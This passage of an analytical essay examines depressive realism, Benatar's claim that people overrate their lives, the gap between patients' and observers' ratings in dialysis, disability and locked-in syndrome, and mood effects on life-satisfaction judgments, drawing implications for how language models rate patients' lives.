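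The type of task matters a great deal for judgments about patients. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* reports that people in a depressive mood were better at telling from video clips who was lying, which the researchers classed as a complex task. But people with severe symptoms were worse at recognising the emotions of others in audio or video clips. Working out whether the woman with brain damage enjoys her music is much more like recognising emotions than like estimating one's control over a light.

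Many of the button experiments used mildly depressed students, so their results may not apply to more severe depression. In 1995 Dobson and Pusch ran a version with clinically depressed women and reported "limited support" for the hypothesis. Bujold and colleagues calculated practically no difference (−0.02) from that study's data. The presence of an observer also seems to matter, but not consistently. In Bujold and colleagues' analysis, depressed participants were more accurate when someone else was in the room (0.22) but not when they were alone (−0.05). But Benassi and Mahler found in 1985 that, with an observer present, depressed students thought they had more control than non-depressed students did.

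### A failed replication

*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) repeated the button task in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes three conditions. In two, participants had no control, and the light came on in either a quarter or three-quarters of the 40 rounds. In the third, they had some control, and the light came on after three-quarters of presses. Participants also estimated their scores on an intelligence test, as a measure of overconfidence.

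Neither sample supported depressive realism. Online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result, though the researchers suspected that anxiety might be responsible. Among the undergraduates, symptoms made little difference to estimates of control. Symptoms did not predict overconfidence in either sample.

According to Jordan News, Alloy replied that this was not a direct replication. Dev and colleagues screened people for depression before the day of the test, so their moods could have changed by then. They asked about control repeatedly during the task instead of only at the end. They repeated only the second of the four original experiments, whose findings Alloy called the least robust. The non-depressed participants also showed no illusion of control.

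The missing illusion is a serious objection, since depressed people can't be more accurate than others about something others already judge correctly. But it also means the effect depends on an error that non-depressed people don't reliably make, even in a task modelled on the original. Alloy's own position is narrower than the popular one. She said "It simply isn't true that depressed people are more accurate" about the world in general, and that they are more accurate only under certain conditions.

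### Predicting what will happen

Predicting everyday events is more like judging a life than estimating control is, because a life is partly made of such events. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues on 372 adults with either very low or clearly elevated depressive symptoms. Participants estimated the chance that each of 20 good events, such as receiving a gift, and 20 bad ones, such as getting a headache, would happen to them in the next month. They also said which of these events had happened in the past month. They did this three times, a month apart, so the researchers could compare their predictions with the events they later reported.

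People with high symptoms underestimated how often good things would happen to them, and people with low symptoms overestimated it. For example, someone who gives each of the 20 good events a 30 per cent chance expects about six to happen. If eight happen, her predictions were 10 percentage points too low on average. People with higher symptoms also predicted bad events less accurately, but they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate them.

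The depressed participants expected fewer good events than the others did and later reported fewer, but they reported more than they had expected. Comparing their predictions with other people's would have shown only that they were less optimistic. The predictions were instead checked against the events participants later reported, which is an imperfect measure of what happened. If depressed people forget some of the good things that happen to them, they underestimated good events by more than the study measured.

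After a good event happened, depressed participants readily raised their estimate of its chances, but by the third survey they had often lowered it again. Their revised estimates for bad events tended to last. So pessimists do not simply fail to notice when things go well.

Some predictions are inaccurate without being too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Moderately more than you wanted to know* cites a study by Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz of forecasts for the 2010 football World Cup, in which more depressed forecasters were less accurate. Their main error was neglecting base rates, meaning how often a type of outcome usually occurs. Their probabilities were further from these rates, especially for rare outcomes.

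A related dispute concerns how people change their predictions. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their risk of misfortunes such as burglary, told them how common each one was, and asked again. Healthy people tended to revise their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse, while depressed people revised them about equally. This looks like optimism that the depressed group lacked.

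Shah, Harris and Hahn replied that the method can make unbiased people look optimistic. Suppose a woman's good locks make her odds of being burgled half the average person's. She learns that the average risk is 30 per cent, which puts her own risk at 17.6 per cent. If she had thought the average was 40 per cent, her earlier estimate for herself would have been 25 per cent, and the good news lowers it by 7.4 points. If she had thought it was 20 per cent, her earlier estimate would have been 11.1 per cent, and the bad news raises it by 6.5 points. In both cases she was 10 points wrong about the average and reasoned correctly, but she revised more after the good news.

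If the method is at fault, the same pattern might appear for events that are neither good nor bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues reported this in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), but Garrett and Sharot failed to replicate it in 2023. The dispute remains open, but it has limited bearing on accuracy, because the size of a revision doesn't show how close the final estimate is to the truth. Someone who revises equally after good and bad news can start far too high and remain too high. Testing accuracy requires finding out what happened, as Maffly-Kipp and colleagues tried to do.

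### From accurate pessimists to bad lives

The argument from depressive realism to a gloomy view of life needs several steps:

1. Depressed people judge more accurately than others do.
2. Their greater accuracy extends to judgments about how good lives are.
3. They rate lives lower than others do.
4. Therefore, lives are worse than most people think.

The evidence supports the claim that pessimistic judgments are more accurate, but only for some tasks, and the advantage is small. Depressed people also made errors when predicting their own coming month, and the largest meta-analysis found them slightly less accurate overall than people without depression.

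Applying these findings to judgments about lives is a much bigger step, and none of these experiments tested it. An experimenter can set how much control a person has over a light, and an event either happens or doesn't. Judging a life also requires deciding how much its events matter to the person living it. A woman could correctly predict that next month will bring her four headaches and two dinners with friends, and still underestimate how much the dinners will be worth to her. She could also judge their value correctly but be wrong about the point at which a life is neither good nor bad on balance.

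Depressed people tend to rate their own lives low, but this may be because their lives are going badly. Depression is unpleasant, and the depressed participants in Maffly-Kipp's study reported fewer good events. Their low ratings could be accurate without being evidence about the lives of people who are not depressed. The argument would work only if depressed and non-depressed judges rated the same lives.

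Suppose a depressed judge rated a life 4 out of 10, a non-depressed judge rated it 7, and the depressed judge was closer to the truth. The true value would then be below 5.5, the midpoint of the two ratings. The life would be worse than the non-depressed judge thought, but it could still be good on balance. A true value of 5.4, for example, would be above the point where a life is neither good nor bad, whether that point was 2 or 5. If depressed judges were more accurate only on average, the true value of a particular life could also be above 5.5, since the better judge can still be further off in some cases.

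These findings don't show that cheerful judges are accurate. Moore and Fresco found a larger positive bias in the non-depressed groups, and Maffly-Kipp's participants with few symptoms expected too many good events. People may well overrate their lives, as the philosopher David Benatar argues on other grounds. But that claim needs evidence about lives, and studies of how people judge a button's control over a light provide very little.

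### What a developer can infer about a model

Suppose a developer gives two models the same 100 patient histories, and one rates the patients' lives at 4 on average while the other rates them at 7. The developer can't tell from these ratings which model is closer to the truth. Even a firm result about depressed people would not settle it. One explanation that Bujold and colleagues discuss is that non-depressed people overestimate their control to protect their self-esteem. A model has no obvious self-esteem at stake when it rates a stranger's life, so there is little reason to expect the model with lower ratings to share any advantage depressed students may have.

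The choice of test cases could easily mislead the developer. If all 100 patients are in severe and constant pain, a model that rates every life 2 will look accurate, just as Dora does when nobody controls the light. If all of them are healthy and content, a model that rates every life 8 will look accurate too. To see whether the ratings rise when lives get better, the developer therefore needs histories from across the range and something to compare the ratings with, such as the patients' own reports.

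Making a model more pessimistic would sometimes be reasonable. If its ratings are consistently one point too high for patients with a certain illness, the developer can subtract a point for those patients. The measured error justifies this, not a general rule that lower ratings are more honest. The correction leaves the order of those patients unchanged, so it can't make the model better at telling which of them have better lives. Most of the models that Cho and Koshiyama tested had positive OptimismBench scores, but even if those models do overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed, lowering all their judgments could make their ratings of patients' lives too low.

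The explanation based on how often students pressed the button may be more useful to developers than the one based on self-esteem. A student who presses the button almost every time has little chance to learn what the light does when it isn't pressed. A model has a similar problem if a patient's notes record every episode of pain but few of her calm evenings. Making the model's tone more cheerful or more sombre would not supply the missing information, so the hospital team would have to ask the nurses about those evenings.

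## Whether people misjudge their own lives, and observers misjudge them more

A developer who checks a model's ratings against patients' own reports assumes that patients know how well their lives are going. The philosopher David Benatar thinks hardly anyone does. In *No life is good* (Philosophy Press), he argues that people overrate their lives and that no human life is good. If he is right, a model that agreed perfectly with patients would rate their lives far too highly. But psychologists have found that healthy people underrate the lives of ill and disabled people, so replacing patients' reports with other people's opinions could increase the error.

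### Benatar's argument

Benatar's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, expect too much of the future, and think their lives are better than average. This is the Pollyanna tendency, named after the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a children's novel.
2. People get used to misfortune. After a while they rate their lives about as highly as before, even if their lives have become worse.
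3. People compare their lives with other people's, so they overlook the bad things that everyone shares.
4. Therefore, people rate their lives too highly.
5. A direct look at human lives shows more bad in them than good.
6. Therefore, human lives are bad on balance.

Benatar accepts that step 4 doesn't establish step 6, because people could exaggerate how good their lives are and still have good lives. So he also needs step 5, which he argues for separately. For example, almost nobody would accept an hour of the worst possible pain in exchange for an hour of the best possible pleasure. Chronic pain is common, but he thinks there is no chronic pleasure. An injury can happen in a second and have effects that last for life, while few benefits arrive that fast or last that long.

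### What people remember

Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, reviews the psychological evidence for Benatar's first three steps. He cites research in which people recalled positive events more often than negative ones, and describes how bad events tend to seem much less bad soon after they happen. An extreme case is Bob Shoemaker, who was a prisoner in Vietnam for eight years, spent three of them in solitary confinement, and was severely tortured. He later said he had gained something from the experience and wouldn't erase it if he could.

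People who recall more good events than bad ones may have had more good events, so researchers need a record made at the time to find a bias. For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues collected such a record from 49 people with kidney failure and 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. Each carried a handheld computer for a week. It beeped at random, usually once in every 90 minutes, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). At the end of the week, they estimated from memory how much of it they had spent in each mood.

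The healthy people's moods averaged 0.83 at the time but 0.60 in memory, so they remembered the week as worse than it had been. The patients averaged 0.70 both times. Riis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which healthy people also underestimated how much of the time they were in good moods. These results show that people don't always remember their lives as better than they were. They don't refute the Pollyanna tendency, since memories of a week may differ from memories of a decade.

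Memory can also bias judgments in either direction, because people summing up a long experience give too much weight to its most intense moment and its end, and too little to how long each part lasted. Suppose a woman has ten hours at −1, one hour at +4 and a last hour at +2. Her average is −0.33, but the average of the peak and the end is +3, so she may remember a slightly bad day as a very good one. If every sign is reversed, she may remember a slightly good day as a very bad one. This bias therefore supports Benatar only if people's most intense moments and the ends of their experiences tend to be pleasant. He thinks the opposite about intensity, at least, because he holds that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good.

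Momentary ratings avoid most of these problems. Benatar has written, in a passage that Marsh quotes, that nobody can be mistaken about whether they are in a positive or negative state right now. If so, he can't dismiss the ratings in Riis's study as the product of rosy memory. The philosopher Dan Haybron is more sceptical, arguing that people can overlook their own moods, especially diffuse ones such as anxiety, even while those moods make their experience worse. He also cites a study in which the average participant felt negative emotions more than a third of the time. That is a lot, but it doesn't show that the bad outweighed the good.

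### Getting used to misfortune

Adaptation is the weakening of people's feelings about their circumstances over time. In *Hedonic adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) define it to include both good and bad circumstances. Marsh reports research suggesting that few misfortunes affect most people's happiness for more than about three months.

Benatar treats adaptation as a source of error, but it can also make a life better. Suppose an invented woman, Farah, rates her life 7 out of 10, loses the use of her legs and drops to 4. Two years later she says 7 again. There are at least three possible explanations:

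- Her days feel as good as they used to. According to hedonism, her welfare has recovered, and 7 is correct.
- Her days still feel worse, but she now gives a 7 to days she would once have called a 4. Researchers call this change in the use of a scale a response shift. Compared with her earlier ratings, the new one is too high.
- She has stopped wanting what she can no longer have. Philosophers call desires that shrink to fit a person's options adaptive preferences. On a desire theory that counts only her present desires, her life may be going well. On an objective-list theory, she may still be missing something valuable.

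Adaptive preferences are the hardest of these problems for anyone who relies on self-reports. Marsh points out that most of us are uncomfortable with the idea of a happy slave or a happy victim of poverty. A slave who rates their life a 7 may be honest and remember it accurately, but most people would still doubt that it is going well.

It is less clear that the same doubt applies to Farah. Everyone gives up some desires and acquires others, and calling her change a distortion assumes that what she gave up was better than what she now values. She can also compare life with and without her disability because she has lived both, whereas the orphan monk in the earlier example knew only the monastery. And adaptation doesn't always stop people from valuing what they lost. Riis's patients estimated that their mood would average 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the 0.70 they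 recorded. If anything, they overrated health, since the healthy people averaged only 0.83.

People get used to good fortune as well as bad, so adaptation doesn't consistently make ratings too high. Someone who moves into a beautiful house may soon stop noticing it. If the house still makes her life better, her rating will be too low. Adaptation can therefore bring ratings closer together, but it doesn't shift them all in the same direction.

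### Comparing lives with other lives

When people say how good their lives are, they may be judging them by the standard of human lives. Benatar objects that this leaves out everything bad that all humans share. He imagines a species, *Homo infortunatus*, whose members suffer much more than most humans do. He argues that we would not be impressed if they defended their lives as good by the standards of their species.

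Marsh cites a common tendency for people to think they are happier than most others, which suggests that some overrate themselves. If 80 per cent of a group say they are happier than the median member, at least 30 per cent of the group are wrong. But they are wrong about their rank, and their lives may still be good. Marsh notes that most drivers and teachers who wrongly think they are great probably aren't terrible.

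Benatar would judge lives by a much higher standard. Sušnik (2020), in *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?*, quotes him as seeing no reason not to use the highest logically possible one. By that standard, 80 years is a short life and the most learned person knows almost nothing. Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, replies that we can imagine much worse lives as easily as much better ones. People could have lived for only a few minutes, or known no more than worms do. If a life could be called bad for being far worse than the best possible life, it could just as reasonably be called good for being far better than the worst.

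Benatar answers that even the best-educated people are much closer to knowing nothing than to knowing everything. Landau agrees about knowledge, but he thinks fortunate people are closer to the good end of the range for pain and pleasure. He also doubts that it matters much how close people are to either end, because the first units of something good are often worth more than later ones. A person may therefore get most of the benefit of knowledge from a tiny fraction of all there is to know.

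An ideal standard shows how far a life is from perfect, but not whether it is above or below neutral. A life at +8 is far below an ideal life at +1,000, but it is still good. Sušnik finds a related tension in Benatar's view that all human lives are very bad but some are worth continuing. Sušnik argues that if Benatar used the same ideal standard to judge whether a life is worth continuing, it would seem that no life could pass. Benatar therefore seems to have used a human standard for that question.

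### From inflated reports to bad lives

Suppose Benatar is right that people overrate their lives, and that they overrate them by two points on a scale from −10 to +10. In the earlier equation, *a* is +2 and *b* is 1. A woman who rates her life +5 has a true welfare of +3, so her life is still good. A man who rates his +1 has a true welfare of −1, so his life is bad although he thinks it is good. The error reverses the sign only for people whose ratings are between 0 and +2. To show that nearly all lives are bad, Benatar would need an error larger than nearly everyone's rating, and the evidence for the Pollyanna tendency doesn't establish an error that large.

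Marsh makes the point more generally. Suppose people would believe their lives were good even if their lives were bad. Their belief would then be no evidence either way, but it could still be true. Similarly, people in a perfect computer simulation would believe they weren't in one, but this doesn't show that we are in one.

So the conclusion depends on step 5, the direct comparison of good and bad. In *Critical Study*, a review of Benatar's 2006 book, Harman (2009) thinks Benatar gives good reason to worry that lives are worse than people think, but not that they are bad overall. She doubts that ordinary hunger and tiredness are always unpleasant, and argues that loving relationships and rewarding work may be valuable enough to outweigh many small discomforts. Landau adds that even if a unit of bad counts for more than a unit of good, a life with a lot of good and a little bad can still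 be good on balance.

Marsh mainly objects that Benatar describes the bad things in life in detail and says little about the good ones. Benatar lists desires that billions of people fail to satisfy, such as being younger or richer. Marsh writes a matching list of desires that billions do satisfy, such as talking to friends and enjoying music, but he doesn't conclude that lives are good. He takes seriously the possibility that many lives are too hard to assess, or so mixed that neither optimism nor pessimism is justified. If so, a well-calibrated judge would often have to answer "I can't tell" or give a rating close to zero.

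Landau also argues that even if people can't judge their own lives, it doesn't follow that they can't judge other people's. An outsider has no need to protect her own self-image and isn't adapting to the patient's illness. This is the best argument for preferring the judgment of an observer, human or machine, to the patient's, although observers make errors of their own.

### What healthy people expect of illness

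The gap between patients and observers has been known since at least 1978. Riis and colleagues cite findings from that year in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people rated the patients' quality of life at 0.39. Those numbers don't show who was wrong, since patients might exaggerate to please the people who care for them or to avoid seeming to complain. Riis and colleagues collected the week of momentary ratings to find out.

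Dialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Riis's patients had three sessions a week of about three hours each and followed a strict diet. The healthy participants read a description of this life and estimated how they would feel living it. Most were told to imagine they had been on dialysis for at least a year, which should have prompted them to allow for adaptation.

| Average mood (−2 to +2) | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
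|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The healthy people guessed that mood would be unpleasant on average, but the patients recorded a pleasant average mood, 1.08 points above the guess. The healthy people also tended to understate their own moods by about 0.2 points, which could explain only a small part of the gap. Given the same description, the patients estimated 0.63, close to what they recorded, so the description wasn't unfairly gloomy.

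The recorded moods of the two groups did not differ significantly, though a study of this size could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.23. So the patients may have been slightly less happy than the healthy people, but they were clearly not as unhappy as the healthy people expected.

Response shift is a serious objection here too. A patient might press "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". The patients' average would still be positive if they only stretched the scale around its neutral point, but even the sign could be wrong if they also moved that point. Riis and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it because, in other work by members of the team, the gap between patients and healthy people was larger, not smaller, when the scale had clearly defined points.

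The team also checked whether unhappy patients had declined to take part. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed. The team asked 126 of those who refused to rate their average mood in a typical week, and the 79 per cent who answered averaged 0.74, almost the same as the participants. Bias from missed beeps is harder to rule out. Patients answered 72 per cent of the beeps, and those who answered fewer were no less happy, but a patient could still have ignored the beeps that came at her worst moments.

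### Disability and locked-in syndrome

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. This contrast is the disability paradox. Nearly half of this group did not describe their quality of life as good or excellent, so the finding does not justify assuming that a particular disabled person is happy.

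Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* reports that the disability paradox did not hold up in long-term Australian data, because people with fewer or milder disabilities had better quality of life. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because disability can make life worse on average even if many disabled people have good lives and outsiders exaggerate how much worse it is. The study also measured health-related quality of life. Such measures usually include physical abilities, so a person who can't walk may score lower regardless of how she feels.

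People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. The 65 whose answers were complete enough to analyse had been locked in for a median of eight years. Forty-seven of them (72 per cent) rated their well-being at 0 or above on a scale from −5 to +5, and the median rating in this group was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

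Most of the people invited are missing from these figures. Seventy-seven never replied, and another 26 replied but skipped the questions about their quality of life. Those 26 had more pain and less education than the people who answered, so they may well have been less happy. The share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of the 103 missing people were happy, to 89 per cent, if all of them were. It would be at least half if 37 or more of the 103 were happy, which is quite possible, but we can't confirm it from the survey. Respondents also needed a helper to fill in the form, and some may have given more cheerful answers because of that.

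The scale was designed to limit response shift. Respondents rated themselves against their own lives rather than against other patients, with +5 as their best period before the syndrome and −5 as their worst period ever. But a score of 0 doesn't mark the point where a life is neither good nor bad. Someone whose worst period was a mildly unhappy year at school could score below 0 while living a good life, and someone whose best period was only bearable could score +3 while living a bad one.

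Fifty-eight per cent of the respondents did not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, including about half of those who rated themselves happy. Yet only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. A person may be content with her life as it is and still refuse a treatment that could leave her worse off, but these answers give some reason to doubt the happiness ratings.

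People who had been locked in for longer were happier. This looks like adaptation, but Bruno and colleagues point out that unhappy patients may die sooner, leaving the happier ones to answer surveys. Following the same people over time removes only part of that problem, because anyone who dies between surveys is still missing from the results. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, researchers surveyed 39 locked-in patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly 75 per cent reported that their quality of life was stable or had improved.

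Observers can also be too optimistic. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 per cent of 51 participants reported pain, and most of those in pain had not told clinical staff about it. A doctor could therefore overestimate how miserable paralysis makes a patient while underestimating her pain.

### The focusing illusion

Observers may rate a patient's life lower than the patient does because they think about the illness much more. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) call this the focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole life while thinking about one part of it give that part too much weight.

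A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a man's illness is worth −5 to him, the rest of his life is worth +4, and the illness accounts for a fifth of what matters in his experience:

0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 4 = +2.2

An observer who agrees about both values, but gives the illness a weight of 0.7, gets a different answer:

0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 4 = −2.3

The observer knows how bad the illness is and how good everything else is, and still judges a good life to be bad.

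Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students in California and the Midwest. Some rated their own lives from −5 to +5, and others guessed the ratings of a similar student at another university. Californians were 2.35 points more satisfied with their climate, but overall life satisfaction was nearly the same in both regions. The students who guessed expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied overall. Differences in expected satisfaction with the weather and with cultural opportunities could account for this error.

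The students also rated their own lives higher (2.79 on average) than others rated the lives of similar students (1.99). Schkade and Kahneman suggest that this may be optimism about oneself, which would support Benatar. But it could equally be undue pessimism about other people, since the 0.8-point difference doesn't show whose ratings are right.

In a smaller study in the same paper, 119 students estimated how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Those who had never known a paraplegic estimated 43 per cent bad moods and 32 per cent good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 per cent bad and 53 per cent good. Knowing someone probably draws attention to the rest of that person's life. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know a paraplegic, and people may hide their bad moods from friends, so the second group's estimates of good moods could be too high.

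The focusing illusion may not explain much of the error about illness. Riis and colleagues cite two studies that make it less plausible, and they put more weight on people's failure to foresee adaptation. An observer who focuses too narrowly on the illness should learn more about the patient's ordinary days, while one who fails to foresee adaptation should ask how people feel after several years with the condition instead of imagining its first week.

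### Learning from both kinds of text

A language model learns from what people write about their own lives and what others write about them, and these accounts can disagree sharply. An essayist in The Common Reader's *The Disability Paradox* admits to flinching at the sight of some disabled people and says the reaction is fear, not empathy. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained*, written from the point of view of disabled people, describes lives with purpose, joy and love despite some pain. A model trained mainly on writing that expresses reactions like the essayist's flinch would absorb the observer's fear along with any facts about the disabled person.

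Riis's results give a rough idea of how much the mixture could matter. Suppose a model's estimate were simply an average of patients' recorded moods and healthy people's guesses, with a share *q* coming from the guesses:

estimate = (1 − q) × 0.70 + q × (−0.38) = 0.70 − 1.08q

With equal shares from patients and healthy people, the estimate would be 0.16, barely positive. If more than about 65 per cent came from healthy people, it would be negative, and the model would rate life on dialysis as unpleasant on average although the patients found it pleasant. Real models don't average their sources this simply. They can pick up differences between kinds of writer, so the wording of a question may affect whose view they reproduce. Written language also tends to favour positive words, which could push their answers upwards.

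Using only what patients write would not remove the skew, because those who write are not a random sample. The locked-in patients who did not report their quality of life had more pain and less education, and people like them probably publish less too. A model trained only on published accounts by locked-in authors might predict with near certainty that a newly paralysed man will be happy, though more than a quarter of those who answered Bruno's survey were not.

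When people can answer for themselves, their own reports are still the better starting point. The evidence that people overrate their lives is mixed. In Riis's study, patients' memories matched their recorded moods, while healthy people's guesses about those moods were off by more than a point on a five-point scale. A model should therefore disagree with a patient about how her days feel only if it has specific evidence, such as untreated pain she has mentioned elsewhere, and not just because her condition sounds terrible.

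Nobody in the same state as the woman with severe brain damage can write about it, so a model's training data on such lives comes only from observers or from the few people who recovered enough to describe them. Adding the 1.08 points by which healthy people underrated life on dialysis would be a mistake, because dialysis patients and locked-in patients can find new interests and change what they hope for, and she may not be able to. She may also be spared the dread that healthy people imagine feeling in her place. If locked-in patients who can communicate often don't tell staff about their pain, her nurses may be missing some of hers.

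## How mood moves the judgment, in people and in models

After a miserable shift, a nurse may rate the life of the woman with brain damage lower than she would have that morning, although nothing about the woman has changed. This would be mood-congruent bias, the tendency to judge or remember things as better in a good mood and worse in a bad one. In the earlier equation for ratings, a bad mood would lower *a*, the average rating of a neutral life, while it lasted. Patients have moods too, so the same bias could distort the self-reports that developers use to check a model.

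A language model may not feel anything, but sad words in a conversation, or a pattern in the model's internal activity, could lower its ratings. Psychologists have studied how mood affects people's judgments for decades, and their early experiments greatly overestimated the effect.

### Memories or feelings

In *Mood and memory* (1981), the psychologist Gordon Bower explained mood effects with an associative network theory, in which each emotion is a unit in memory linked to events that occurred with it. Feeling the emotion activates the unit, which makes the linked events easier to recall. A sad man who wonders how his life is going would therefore think of his divorce sooner than of his daughter's wedding. If his life contains ten good events and ten equally bad ones, and he recalls three of the good and seven of the bad, he will judge his life to be bad even though it is balanced.

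Bower also reported that sad readers paid more attention to sad material in a story, identified with a sad character and remembered more about that character. Similarly, a nurse who reads a patient's notes on a bad day might remember the episodes of pain and forget the evenings with music.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore doubted this explanation, partly because it didn't match their own experience. In *Mood as Information* (2003), they recall that things just felt better on good days, without much selective remembering. They proposed that people use their feelings as information. Someone evaluating something implicitly asks "How do I feel about this?" and can mistake their existing mood for a reaction to it.

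The two explanations make different predictions about a man who learns that his sadness comes from the weather. If sadness works by bringing sad events to mind, those events should still lower his rating of his life. If he has been treating his sadness as a response to his life, learning the cause should make him disregard the sadness.

According to Schwarz and Clore, people mistake the source of a mood more easily than the source of an emotion, because an emotion is usually about something. A woman who is angry with her landlord knows why, and is unlikely to mistake her anger for dissatisfaction with her life. After the anger fades into general irritability, its source is less obvious, and the irritability may influence unrelated judgments more than the anger did.

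### The 1983 experiments

Schwarz and Clore tested these predictions in two experiments, published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. The first took place in a small, dark, soundproof room, where they told 61 undergraduates that the study was about memory for sound. Some students also heard that the room had made earlier participants feel tense and depressed, some heard that it had made them feel elated, and the rest heard nothing about its effects. While waiting for a test on piano notes, each student described a happy or sad event from their life in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life.

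This design favoured the memory explanation, because the students had just spent a long time recalling an event that matched their mood. Students who described a sad event were less satisfied with their lives, but not if they believed the room was making them feel depressed. The sad event was still fresh in their minds, so the feeling seemed to matter more than the memory. Students who felt sad in a room that was supposed to cheer them up gave especially low ratings. Beliefs about the room made little difference to students who had described a happy event.

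For the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 students, either on the first two sunny days of spring or on two rainy days, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. She pretended to be calling from out of town so that she could ask some of them in passing what the weather was like. She told others the study was about weather and mood, and didn't mention the weather to the rest. Students who heard nothing about the weather were less satisfied on rainy days than on sunny ones. When the interviewer drew attention to the weather, the difference disappeared.

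Mood may also change how carefully people think. Schwarz and Clore describe later experiments in which sad people examined the content of an argument closely and happy people did not. A sad nurse might therefore read the notes more thoroughly but still rate the woman's life too low. In the equation, her mood would reduce the error term and lower *a*.

### How large the effect looks now

The weather effect in 1983 was 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10, according to Simonsohn's *Rain & Happiness* (2015). That is larger than the difference between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse, which is about 1.5 points on the same scale.

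The study was also small. With two kinds of weather and three ways of handling the topic, each group contained about 14 students. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.69 points, so the difference between two groups had a standard error of

1.69 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.64

In a study of this size, a difference had to reach about 1.3 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were a quarter of a point, any significant result in the right direction would overestimate it at least fivefold.

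Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, finds the same weakness in other early experiments on mood and life satisfaction. They had an average of 11 people per group and typically reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. Effects that large are hard to explain, because an experimenter who puts people in a bad mood changes their satisfaction only by way of the mood:

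effect on satisfaction = effect on mood × effect of mood on satisfaction

Suppose a sad film lowers mood by one standard deviation, and a drop of that size in mood lowers satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations. The film should then lower satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations. But the reported effects on satisfaction were at least as large as the effects such methods usually have on mood itself.

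Larger studies have found much smaller effects. In 2013 Lucas and Lawless compared the life satisfaction of almost a million Americans with the weather at the time and found no systematic effect, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Yap and colleagues (2017) tested mood more directly, repeating earlier mood experiments in nine studies with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. Most of the effects were not significant. Lucas puts the combined effect at about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average. Given the spread of ratings in the 1983 weather study, that is about a quarter of a point. Detecting such a small effect reliably would take around 700 people in each group.

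Studies disagree about whether the weather affects life satisfaction. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found an effect in two Canadian health surveys that was stronger among women and people in poor health. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a large Chinese study in which people were slightly more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days. Feddersen and colleagues (2015) argue that whole-day weather data may miss the effect of the weather at the time of the interview. But Simonsohn describes the effect in Feddersen and colleagues' Australian data, with 90,000 observations, as basically zero. A very small effect would fit most of these results, but a difference of 1.7 points fits none of the larger studies.

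Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattributed moods, not weather, and that the weather surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could be right even if rain has no effect on people's ratings. Yap's results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because those studies tested the effect of mood itself.

Evidence from everyday changes in mood is more mixed. Lucas describes a 2004 study by Eid and Diener, who followed people for three months. Their moods varied considerably, but their life satisfaction varied little, and those small changes were only weakly related to mood. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, which asked people repeatedly about their current feelings and satisfaction, found a closer connection and concluded that people probably use their current emotions to judge how satisfied they are. But this correlation doesn't show that mood influences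 the ratings, because an event such as a promotion can both improve a woman's mood and give her a good reason to be more satisfied with her life.

How many lives people would call bad depends on the size of the effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that accurate ratings have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and that a bad mood lowers everyone's rating by the same amount.

| | Called bad if the zero point is 2 | Called bad if the zero point is 5 |
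|---|---|---|
| No mood effect | 2.3% | 31% |
| Mood lowers ratings by 0.15 standard deviations | 3.2% | 36% |
| Mood lowers ratings by 1 standard deviation | 16% | 69% |

With an effect of 0.15, a passing bad mood is a minor reason to doubt what a patient says about her life. If mood affected self-reports as much as it seemed to in 1983, researchers could hardly use them without first checking people's moods.

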